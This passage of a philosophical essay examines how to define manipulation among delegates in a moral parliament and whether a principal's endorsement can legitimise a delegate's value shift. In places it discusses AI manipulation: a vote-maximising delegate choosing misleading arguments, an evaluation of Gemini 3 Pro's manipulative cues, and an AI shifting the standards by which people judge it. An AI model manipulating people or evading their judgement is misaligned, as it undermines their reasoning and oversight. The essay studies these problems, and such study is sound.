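| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | | 0 × 0 = 0 |

If the rat project is not an option, the donor funds disease eradication. Adding it lowers the all-species theory's fallback from 10 to −50, which weakens that theory's bargaining position, and the donor funds cash transfers instead. A humans-only delegate could therefore gain a point by proposing the rat project, even though neither side wants it.

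Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest removing an option before working out the fallback if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This would exclude the rat project as it stands. But if the research were slightly more promising and scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory, it would rank highest on that theory and so stay on the list. The donor would then fund cash transfers again.

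## Whether manipulation can be defined at all

Someone might use the word "manipulation" for a guilt trip, a true but misleading statistic, a threat to close the village school or a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, though these have little in common. The accounts based on reason, trickery and pressure each explain some of these tactics well and others poorly. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will fit them all. Others think that manipulation isn't a distinct kind of wrong, or that a rule against it doesn't need a definition.

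### Six features and no boundary

In 1995 the philosopher Felicia Ackerman listed features that people associate with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and argued that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed this idea in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing one person as operating another like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on whether the manipulator intends to operate the target this way, gets inside the target's head, exploits a psychological weakness, hides what is going on, causes effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in that situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so clear cases shade into innocent ones without a boundary.

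Suppose a chair made this into a rule by forbidding any speech with at least three of Cohen's six features. Two speeches could then break the rule without sharing a feature, and nobody could say why the limit was three and not four. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but we can measure speed, and we have no instrument for measuring how far a speaker has influenced someone's thinking. The rule could also become more lenient as behaviour got worse, because if delegates use selective evidence and guilt trips every day, everyone comes to expect them, and under the last feature they then count as less manipulative.

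Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks that soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, and that people would get on much worse without such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people usually say "manipulation" to express disapproval, and that a neutral definition still leaves open why the wrongful cases are wrong. The chair would face the same question, because on Cohen's account a plain ban on manipulation would stop a delegate from putting a nervous opponent at ease before a negotiation.

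### Wrong because of some other right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because the manipulator infringes some other right. In a summary that Soziopolis reprints, she explains that these are rights against other people's interference, distinct from a right to act autonomously. Her evidence includes cases in legal advocacy, negotiation and games where manipulation seems to wrong nobody.

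*Manipulation in Work and Play* objects that people disagree about the ethics of manipulative tactics in these areas, so Gibert's intuitions about them don't prove much. It also argues that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Almost everything delegates do in a moral parliament is advocacy or negotiation, so this dispute applies to them too, and we can't defend their tactics by pointing out that lawyers use the same ones.

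Gibert's view is still attractive to a designer, who can write down what rights the delegates have, perhaps including a right to truthful answers about evidence and a right not to be threatened. But an advocate who repeats one experiment until a delegate is nearly certain that clams suffer has not lied or threatened anyone. To forbid this, the designer needs a right not to have one's biases exploited, which looks like a restated rule against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Gibert needs rights we have independent reason to believe in. This objection matters if she is explaining why manipulation is wrong in general, but a designer who only wants a good list of rules can add one against repetition.

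Her view also suggests that the person with a complaint may be the one the delegate represents. If the conservationist's delegate converts the farmer's delegate, the converted delegate may be happy, but the farmer has lost her only representative. The farmer could claim a right to keep a representative who shares her values. Without exceptions, though, that right would forbid every shift in values, including one she went through herself.

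### Rules for particular tactics

Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists often do better to identify the feature that made someone complain of manipulation, and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the ordinary concept. He still proposes a legal right against manipulation, with an approximate definition covering the forms governments should regulate.

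Making rules against specific tactics works well for a complaint about repetition. The chair can require speakers to say when they are citing an experiment that the delegates have already heard about, without deciding whether the advocate for the clams is a manipulator. But somebody has to notice each tactic before there can be a rule against it, and a clever delegate will look for one that the rules don't cover.

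In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2023) argues that the objection to manipulation gets stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as the attempt to bypass deliberation becomes more successful. Selfishness is a poor test for delegates, who may have no interests of their own. A delegate who will do anything for the forest isn't selfish, and could be more dangerous for that reason.

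### Recklessness and indifference

Most accounts of manipulation as trickery require an intention to lead someone astray. Marcia Baron thinks this requirement is too strong. In her view, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how, and may not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and seem designed to, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

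Klenk puts the fault entirely in what the manipulator fails to care about. Someone manipulates if they choose a method of influence because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the listener. A method reveals reasons if it helps the listener to recognise and act on them. A picture or a display of feeling can do this, so showing the slaughterhouse film need not be manipulative. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true.

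Klenk first called this fault negligence or carelessness, which is an odd description of Iago. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, replies that Iago plans his scheme with great care but pays no attention to what Othello has reason to do. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses "indifference" instead, because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy.

The change of wording may also repair a gap in the theory. Klenk originally proposed two conditions for avoiding manipulation: the speaker would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and the chosen method does reveal them. He added the second because of a case in which you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him. But a proof always reveals reasons to Spock, so it meets the second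 condition as easily as the first. The original test would therefore clear everyone who argued with a parliament of perfect reasoners. Under the later version, the aim of revealing reasons must explain the speaker's choice, so someone who sends Spock a proof only to get his vote fails the test.

### A delegate built only to win votes

Klenk's later version judges an influence by its function, so it applies to things that may have no intentions. His example is YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. The system may offer someone an extremist video regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it.

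A delegate built only to win votes would be manipulative in the same way whenever it spoke, even if everything it said was true and relevant. Suppose it can make a sound argument about flooding or a misleading one. With one audience, the sound argument would win 15 votes and the misleading one 10, so the delegate uses the sound one. With another, the sound argument would win 8 votes and the misleading one 12, so it uses the misleading one. A delegate that sought votes only with arguments that reveal reasons would use the sound one both times.

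The two delegates give the first audience the same speech, so a chair who reads the transcript can't tell them apart. She could find the difference by trying both on practice audiences. Klenk suggests a comparison of this kind, between the method a speaker chose and the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. On his account, the chair should inspect how a delegate selects its arguments as well as what it says.

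This would be a useful inspection, but it wouldn't settle what to do about the votes. The 15 delegates who heard the sound argument learned something true about flooding, and it would be strange to make them change their votes back because the speaker had the wrong motive. Klenk admits that his criterion may classify too many AI systems as manipulative. In his 2022 chapter he also separates manipulating from being manipulated, and counts someone's behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it. The chair would then have to decide whether those 15 had suffered an injustice, and Kira's delegates probably disagree about what justice requires.

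### Counsel, manipulation and free will

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the ordinary distinction between counsel and manipulation rests on a confused picture of free will. Byrnes works on the safety of future brain-like AI systems, and wanted a definition of manipulation to build into one. He thinks people imagine the will as a cause that is not itself caused by anything. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back past Ahmed to Bob's will, and say that Bob manipulated him. But neither man's will is uncaused, because what each of them wants depends on his biology, his circumstances and his last conversation.

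Byrnes therefore thinks that the better an adviser can predict people, the less sense the distinction will make to it. He adds that whether we call an influence "counsel" depends partly on whether we like it, and that people who are good at changing others' desires tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI with a rule against manipulation might describe its own influence the same way.

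Several readers objected in the comments. One described deception without mentioning free will: A tells H something false, H acts on it, and the result serves A's preferences. Another pointed out that we can make sense of will and agency even if everything has a cause. Byrnes replied to the first that he discussed free will mainly to make readers take seriously the possibility that no good definition exists. The objections seem right, since a distinction can be useful even if people explain it badly. But the description of A and H depends on H's preferences staying the same, so it doesn't help when A changes what H wants, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

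Manipulation is easier to define for delegates than for people in one respect. We only need to trace the vote of the farmer's delegate to the farmer's values, wherever she got them, and not to an uncaused will. If her delegate votes for the forest because the conservationist's delegate gave it a new aim, the vote traces back to the conservationist instead, unless the delegate changed because it was correctly imitating a change the farmer would have made.

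### Three technical substitutes

Byrnes then looks for a definition that doesn't depend on free will. In 2024, Max Harms proposed a stopgap that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. Harms conceded that this would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, because a plain fact can change what someone wants.

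Harms replied that he meant ultimate values, not plans. An AI could tell him a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, though he still didn't know how to give his kind of AI such an abstract goal. In Kira's parliament, Harms's rule would allow someone to tell the no-pork delegates that the pie contains mushrooms, but would forbid the slaughterhouse film.

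With several speakers, the meaning of "doing nothing" is also unclear. Suppose a delegate for some third view gives farmland a weight of 60 and forest 40. The conservationist's delegate moves these weights to 50–50, and the farmer's delegate then moves them back. The farmer's delegate has changed the listener's values by ten points compared with what they would have been if it had kept quiet, but those values are the same as if nobody had spoken. Harms allows an exception for a story that cancels some other pressure, but each side will claim that the other applied pressure first.

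A second substitute is an adviser that provides relevant information and is indifferent to what the listener ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions well, but he objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and that changing someone's beliefs often changes their desires. He wants an AI that notices his confusions and works out how to correct them. One commenter suggested that the AI could try to help the listener fully understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. This seems a good answer, and a neutral clerk briefing the delegates could work that way, but an advocate couldn't because its job is to care about the conclusion.

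Another commenter proposed a test for the same kind of indifference. An adviser is probably manipulating its listeners if it brings them all to the same conclusion, whatever they valued at the start, whereas the results of honest advice depend on who is listening. The commenter noticed that this test is difficult to apply because good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer, as a proof that clams suffer ought to do for all of Kira's delegates.

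Finally, an AI could learn from people which conversations they consider good or bad, and avoid the bad ones. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition. He also worries that an AI could gradually change the standards by which people judge it. He says the judgement should come before the conversation, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. In the comments, one reader thought human judgement would work well enough if the AI warned people about borderline cases and let them decide. Another replied that an AI trying to get its way would look for methods that its listeners didn't recognise as manipulation, even though they would object if they saw the whole process from outside. For a parliament, this is a reason to choose judges who don't sit through the debate as its targets. (Byrnes also considers comparing people with idealised copies of themselves,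 which is close to asking what a principal would endorse.)

### What the raters have to decide

People who test AI systems for manipulation need a definition they can apply to thousands of replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The paper measures it by counting eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

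The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had the same hidden goal but no such instruction. More cues didn't reliably mean more influence, and people who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. A chair who counted a speaker's cues would therefore learn little about how many votes they had won.

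Other definitions are based on results. Akbulut and colleagues contrast theirs with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Kira's delegates would also disagree about what counts as significant harm, since some of them would include a pork pie.

A chair could check some of the eight cues against the facts. For example, a claim of urgency is false if there is no deadline. But "a family will lose its home if you vote for the forest" may be an appeal to guilt or a relevant consequence, and under the definition the rater has to decide which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty about a plan that really is seriously immoral may not be manipulative. A rater therefore needs a view about what is immoral before deciding whether a speaker has used guilt improperly.

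Results from Akbulut and colleagues suggest that raters find manipulation cues hard to identify. They used a language model to spot the cues, and it matched experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples. On harder examples, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. The experts then labelled a few of the harder examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the ordinary raters.

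### How precise the rule must be

Suppose A won all 20 of its converts from B improperly, and the chair returns to B the ones she identifies. If she identifies 95% of them, she returns 19 and B wins by 44 votes to 31. If she identifies 57%, she returns 11 and A still wins, 39 to 36. A rule that moves votes therefore has to be precise enough for the chair to apply to hard cases, and nobody seems to have a definition of manipulation that precise.

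The rule could be vaguer if the penalty were smaller. If the chair's only response to a suspicious speech were to give B time to answer it, a mistake would waste a few minutes, and she could rely on a test as loose as Cohen's six features. She could save heavier penalties for specific offences that every delegate can recognise, such as inventing a deadline or presenting an old experiment as a new one.

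Even with a list of offences, she wouldn't know what to do if an honest and moving speech led the farmer's delegate to love the forest. She could study the speech for a long time without learning whether the farmer had lost anything by it, so asking the farmer might be quicker.

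## The principal's endorsement as a test

The farmer took no part in the debate that converted her delegate, so nobody there could flatter her, frighten her or wear her down. This makes her an appealing choice to judge what happened. The endorsement test is the proposal that a delegate's value shift is legitimate if and only if its principal, suitably informed, would approve of it. A chair who applied it wouldn't have to decide whether the valley should be forest or, at first sight, define manipulation.

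The farmer could give her approval in several ways. She could approve a method of persuasion before the session and accept whatever changes it produced. She could wait for the result and approve that. She could listen to the arguments that converted her delegate, then decide. Or the chair could ask what an idealised farmer would say, one who knew every relevant fact and made no mistakes in reasoning. The same conversion can pass one of these tests and fail another.

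All of them need a principal who can approve of something, so the test matters mainly when the principals are people. Kira hardly needs the test because she can reallocate the seats herself by changing her probabilities.

### Wants about wants

The idea comes from a question in the philosophy of autonomy about what makes a desire a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer was based on the wants people have about their own wants. His example, discussed in course notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to take it. Frankfurt thought the addict's will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that, on this view, people act autonomously when they endorse the desire they act on, wherever the endorsement came from.

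A hypnotist could defeat that test by implanting both the desire and the endorsement. A parliament is better protected because the new desire and the endorsement belong to different minds. If a hypnotist manipulates the farmer's delegate, the farmer is unaffected and can still reject the new desire.

Critics also asked why an endorsement should count unless the person also endorsed that endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop at a commitment someone makes without reservation and sees no reason to reconsider. Whether or not this works for a single mind, the designers of a parliament have already chosen to stop at the farmer's current values. They give her a seat because of those values and don't ask whether her parents pressed them on her. This is a large assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*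 (2003) warns that oppression can taint people's judgements about their own desires as much as the desires themselves.

Gerald Dworkin tried to rule out the case of the hypnotist with a condition he called procedural independence. Dworkin (1981) says in *The Concept of Autonomy* that the process by which people come to identify with their motives must meet certain constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later formulation that rules out any influence that makes this process "in some way alien to the individual".

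This brings back the problem the endorsement test seemed to avoid. To know whether the farmer's approval counts, the chair has to know whether anyone manipulated her into giving it. Medical ethicists, most of whom think manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, have the same problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Still, the chair's task has become easier, because she can keep interested speakers away from one farmer much more reliably than she can referee a debate among a hundred delegates.

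Vice argues that Dworkin's two conditions are too weak even together. One of her examples is Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens has thought at length about what makes a great butler and identifies with the ideal he arrived at, but that ideal stops him from questioning his employer or noticing what he has given up. Vice concludes that what people value matters, as well as how they came to value it. A chair could hardly adopt this conclusion, because she would have to tell some principals that their values were the wrong kind to have.

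### How a value came about

John Christman tried to solve the problem by considering how a person came to hold a value. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if she meets three conditions. First, she didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

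People sometimes love a result but hate the process that produced it. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admitted this was a problem for his model and gave the example of a pianist who loves being able to play but hated his teacher's techniques. In his later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman instead tests whether the person would accept the value once she knew how she had acquired it. Suppose a woman discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers tortured her years ago, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow the cause, her devotion isn't autonomous. By contrast, someone may think his upbringing was too strict and still be content with the person it made him.

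Christman requires only that the person not be alienated from the value; she needn't endorse it wholeheartedly. She is alienated from it if she feels it as an outside constraint and wants to be rid of it. Most people accept parts of themselves with some irony, and he thinks this is probably healthy. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) objects that Christman wavers between excluding any alienation and excluding only the deep kind, and so overlooks the many cases between wholehearted endorsement and repudiation.

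These middle cases could decide a vote. Suppose each of the 20 delegates who left B for A represents one person. When the chair tells these 20 people everything, six approve, nine have mixed feelings and five are appalled. If a value shift needs the principal's approval, the chair returns 14 delegates to B, which then wins by 39 votes to 36. If a shift stands unless the principal repudiates it, she returns only five, and A wins by 45 to 30.

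Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a reason to doubt it. For the nine with mixed feelings, this presumption favours A unless one of them has a specific complaint.

### Permission in advance

Suppose that before the session, the farmer tells the chair that her delegate may change its aims only in response to true statements from speakers who declare whose side they are on. The timing is good because she decides before anyone has tried to influence her or her delegate. She also has to decide only once.

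But she can't foresee everything her permission will allow. The prosecutor who chose her own investigation also kept to the truth, and she still won twice as many convictions as the facts supported. The farmer would probably have agreed to experiments on those terms. The principal might also be too generous and let her delegate adopt whatever aims the assembly thinks best, in which case she would have approved in advance the loss of her only representative. Historical accounts like Christman's have a similar difficulty with people who freely choose to give up their autonomy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

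Requiring advance permission can also rule out changes that the farmer would later be glad of. At fifteen, she may have thought farming was dull and avoided anything likely to change her mind, until a summer of lambing did. If she had been able to decide at that age what was allowed to persuade her, she might not have the values that her delegate is now supposed to protect.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that make such permission especially hard to give. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines having the chance to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one will change what you care about. Your friends who have done it say they love their new lives and would never go back, but their approval may only reflect preferences they gained by becoming vampires. Paul thinks having a first child is the same kind of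 choice.

Learning to love wild land might be another transformative experience. The farmer can't imagine that life beforehand, and if she judges it afterwards, she does so as the person it has made her. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience in order to discover who they will become. The farmer might be willing to do that herself but not to let her delegate do it while her farm was at stake.

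### Hearing the result

After the debate, the chair could tell the farmer that her delegate now values wild land for its own sake and ask whether she approves. If the farmer's values haven't changed, she will almost certainly say no, because she is judging the new aim by the old one. Her answer shows that she and her delegate disagree, which the chair already knew, but it doesn't show whether anyone did anything wrong.

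If the farmer's values have changed too, she will say yes, whatever changed them. Beth, the academic whom the dean's psychologists brainwashed into loving her work, would also say yes. Yudkowsky makes the same point about himself in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He would prefer the AI to judge his possible futures by his current values.

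That would rule out the heroin. It would also rule out the summer of lambing, unless the fifteen-year-old already had some wish to discover new things to care about. Many people do, and that wish may be what separates the changes they welcome from the ones they fear.

The chair should also consider who tells the farmer that her delegate has changed its aim. If the converted delegate tells her, as seems natural, it will make the best case it can for its new aim, and it may know better than anyone what persuades her. A manipulator who has won over the delegate could then get the farmer's approval without ever meeting her.

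### Hearing the same arguments

The farmer could instead hear whatever her delegate heard. If the speeches convince her too, the delegate has changed its mind as she would have, which is what Jarrett and colleagues want from a digital representative. She also has a chance to discover that the forest's advocates have a good argument, which she wouldn't have if she learned only the result.

However, the speeches will have the same faults when the farmer hears them. Suppose an advocate misled the delegate by mentioning one experiment three times. If the delegate is an accurate copy of the farmer, she will make the same mistake. The more accurate the copy, the less evidence her agreement adds, and if the copy were perfect, she would agree with every conversion, whether or not the persuasion was honest.

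One remedy is to tell the farmer how the persuasion worked as well as what the speakers said. The chair might explain that all three mentions referred to one experiment. If the farmer still prefers the forest, the repetition wasn't what persuaded her. This is close to Christman's question about whether someone would keep a value after learning how they came to hold it. The remedy works only if the chair has noticed the trick, but the chair doesn't need to decide whether it was manipulation.

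Christman also wants the person's reflection to be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that severely limited her chances to raise questions. A chair could check for most of these without an agreed theory of manipulation, but would find it harder to rule out ordinary self-deception. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is plainly in love with his cousin but decides, on reflection, that he feels only friendly concern. A farmer who reflects on her attachment to the land might misreport it in the same way.

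Asking someone whether she endorses a value can also change her answer. In another of Christman's examples, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner may well be shaken, even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. If the chair asks the farmer every month whether she still puts her family's farm first, the farmer may begin to wonder why.

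A designer could avoid disturbing her by predicting her answer, but Christman concedes that hypothetical conditions are notoriously problematic, because irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done. The farmer might approve on a sunny morning and refuse after a bad night's sleep. In the 2009 version of his account, which Quante quotes, Christman imagines her reflecting "over a variety of conditions". This would reduce the effect of accidents, but if a designer simulated her reflections 100 times and she approved in 60 of them, somebody would still have to decide whether 60 was enough.

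### What people outside the room accept

Citizens' panels offer some evidence about how people respond when others deliberate on their behalf. The organisers usually select members of the public at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and publish the panel's conclusions. Everyone else then has to judge conclusions they had no part in reaching.

Voters sometimes reject the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters agreed, but the change needed 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% agreed. Ontario's assembly recommended a different system by 94 votes to 8, and about 37% of voters supported it in 2007. Most citizen panels have influenced neither policy nor public opinion, according to research reviewed in *Do Voters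 Trust Deliberative Minipublics* (Már and Gastil, 2021).

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a panel from everything else in a campaign, which referendums can't do. Researchers tell some randomly chosen people what a panel concluded and compare their answers with those of people who weren't told. Ingham and Levin's *Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion* used this method to study opinion on Social Security, the American public pension system. Már and Gastil ran survey experiments in three American states on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for other voters.

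On average, the people Már and Gastil surveyed were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. People of colour trusted the panels more than white people did, the poor more than the rich, and the young more than the old. Yet the panels' statements affected what people knew and how they meant to vote, largely regardless of whether they trusted the panel.

A chair who wanted to know whether principals endorsed a conversion might therefore find that many of their opinions had moved in the same direction, but that fewer principals approved of the people who had persuaded them. The endorsement test requires that approval, so a change of opinion is not enough to pass it.

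The influence may also spread through conversation. Lazer, Sokhey and colleagues (2015), in *Expanding the Conversation*, randomly selected constituents to attend an online session with their senator and collected data on the people they normally talked to. Those who attended discussed the topic more with people they knew. If delegates could talk to their principals, a delegate's conversion might spread to its principal in the same way, and the farmer would no longer be an independent judge by the time the chair asked her.

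Van der Does and Jacquet's *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of panels' effects on the wider public and their lasting effects on their own members. It found the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

There is also a dispute about which opinion should count when the panel and the public disagree. Before a series of American town meetings on the federal deficit, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs warned officials not to let deliberative forums fool them into believing in a "phantom public" that would support cuts to Social Security. Large majorities of Americans opposed almost any cut. Good Authority's *The America Speaks Forums and Public Opinion about Social Security* reports their warning and adds that anyone who appeals to informed opinion must first defend the information people received.

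A defender of the panels would reply that the majority hadn't studied the problem, and the farmer's delegate could say the same about the farmer. But the Canadian votes suggest that outsiders often reject conclusions reached without manipulation, so a chair shouldn't take a principal's refusal as proof of manipulation.

### The farmer who knows everything

A designer might hope to avoid these difficulties by asking a better-informed version of the farmer, like the extrapolated people in Yudkowsky's proposal. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers using idealised people to define manipulation. An AI would be counselling someone if it moved them towards the conclusions that an idealised copy of them would reach with unlimited time to reflect, and manipulating them if it moved them away from those conclusions.

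Philosophers have used similar ideal versions of a person to explain what is good for that person. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and show why the ideal version has to act as an adviser. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed copy of her already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. The copy's own desires are therefore a bad guide to what the real person should do, but the copy can still advise her to look up the time.

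David Sobel published four objections to these theories in 1994. One is that people's outlooks change over time, so there are many ideal versions of the farmer. The version based on her at 30 may give different advice from the version based on her at 60, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

Sobel also thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. In the best procedure he can offer, an ideal adviser lives each life in turn, loses her memory after each, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering life as a conservationist may be very different from living it, so she may still misjudge it. The procedure might also drive her mad. And after experiencing perfection, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her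 ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati, who gave ideal-adviser theories their name in 1995, raised a related worry about authority. Someone who had absorbed all that information would be a very different person, so it isn't obvious why the real farmer should defer to that person any more than to a wise stranger.

Some comparisons don't need an adviser who has lived both lives. In *Against utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's work, one participant imagines that Alice spends her only day alive reading a good book while angry baboons beat Bob up for all of his. We can tell that Alice's life is better without having lived Bob's. But the farmer's choice between two landscapes that people love isn't much like this.

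Muehlhauser and Williamson reply to Sobel by proposing a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the same person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and trade with each other over what to advise. This gives them a way to reach a decision without anyone having to live several lives or lose her memory. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the last objection may still apply, since the members might all look down on the real person.

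In the comments, Yudkowsky suggests that this contempt comes from judging everything relative to what one is used to. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so a perfected person sees ordinary life as a terrible loss. An AI would have to remove this inconsistency anyway to get coherent advice. Another reader thinks the perfected version should advise raising the ordinary person to its own level.

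Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that no member of their parliament will have experienced every life, and that if most possible lives would drive a person mad, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". They add that the members might be conscious enough that their creators would have duties to them. These imperfections trouble them less than they would trouble Sobel, because they want a way to find out roughly what is good for someone rather than a definition of it.

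The reply also creates a problem for the endorsement test. The chair wanted to know what the farmer would endorse because delegates can talk each other out of their values, and idealised farmers in a parliament could do the same. If the version who became a conservationist is a gifted speaker, she may convert the others, and the chair would need another test to decide whether those conversions were legitimate. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention only voting and trading, so they could forbid persuasion, but the result would then depend on how many versions of each kind the designer had appointed.

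### One conversion, several verdicts

Suppose the conservationist's delegate tells a true story about a family in the next valley who let their farm go wild 20 years ago. Every summer the grandchildren come back to watch otters on land where their grandfather kept sheep. The delegate doesn't mention that three of the five families who gave up farming in that valley regret it. The farmer's delegate is deeply moved, comes to love wild land for its own sake, and plans to vote for the forest.

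Before the session, the farmer agreed that speakers who declare their side could make true statements to her delegate. When the chair tells her the result, she is furious. Then she hears the story that won over her delegate, and it wins her over too.

| How the farmer judges the conversion | Her verdict |
|---|---|
| In advance, from the method | Approves |
| Afterwards, from the result alone | Refuses |
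| After hearing the same story | Approves |
| As an idealised adviser | Depends on which version the chair consults |

Two idealised farmers know the same facts, including about all five families. One has spent her whole life on the land and refuses, while the other has spent ten years living beside a restored forest and approves.

A majority of these verdicts would be a poor guide, because the farmer didn't think of omissions when she approved the rules, and she didn't know about this one when she approved the result after hearing the story. Her anger at the bare result is no better informed. The chair would learn more by telling the actual farmer about the other four families and asking her again. This would give her the missing information that her idealised version has, without the chair having to imagine a farmer who has lived several lives.

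If she changes her mind, the omission probably caused the conversion, and the conversion shouldn't stand. If she still approves, the chair has a fairly good reason to accept it, though not a conclusive one, because there may be other omissions that nobody has noticed.

### How much an endorsement proves

A principal's approval is not enough to make a value shift legitimate, because a manipulator can produce the approval along with the shift. The more often principals approve of shifts caused by manipulation, the weaker their approval is as evidence of legitimacy.

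Suppose the chair thinks that half of all conversions are honest. When principals hear only the original speeches, they approve of 80% of the honest conversions and 70% of the manipulated ones. If a principal approves, the chance that the conversion was honest is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53

The chair has learned almost nothing. Now suppose an independent clerk tells principals about omissions and repetition. They become warier and approve of only 60% of the honest conversions, but of only 15% of the manipulated ones. The chance that an approved conversion was honest is now

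0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.80

If the principal refused to endorse a conversion, the chance that it was honest would fall from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.85), or 32%. The chair should take a refusal seriously, but about a third of refused conversions would still be honest.

Persuasion can also be honest without the principal's approval. The conservationist's delegate might tell the farmer's delegate about all five families, answer every question and win it over, while the farmer hears the same conversation and is unmoved. Nobody has done anything wrong. But the farmer's delegate now wants something that the farmer, fully informed, doesn't want, and it shouldn't vote for that in her name.

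So the farmer's informed refusal means her delegate may not act on its new aim. It doesn't establish whether anyone manipulated the delegate, so she can have her vote back without accusing the conservationists of anything. She may block a change she would eventually have welcomed, but she can still change her mind next year, whereas it would be much harder to turn the forest back into a farm.

The test works only if the principal judges more independently than her delegate did. She may not if the assembly's most persuasive speaker also gets to explain the delegate's change of view to her.

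## Unequal power to persuade

The conservationist's delegate could win most of its debates without hiding facts or exploiting biases, because it debates better than the others. A delegate's rhetorical power is its ability to change other delegates' minds, whatever the merit of its case. Newberry and Ord specify how many delegates each view gets, but not how well those delegates can argue.

### Where rhetorical power comes from

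A delegate may be persuasive because of its skill, knowledge, thinking speed, speaking time, social standing, or closeness to what the audience already believes.

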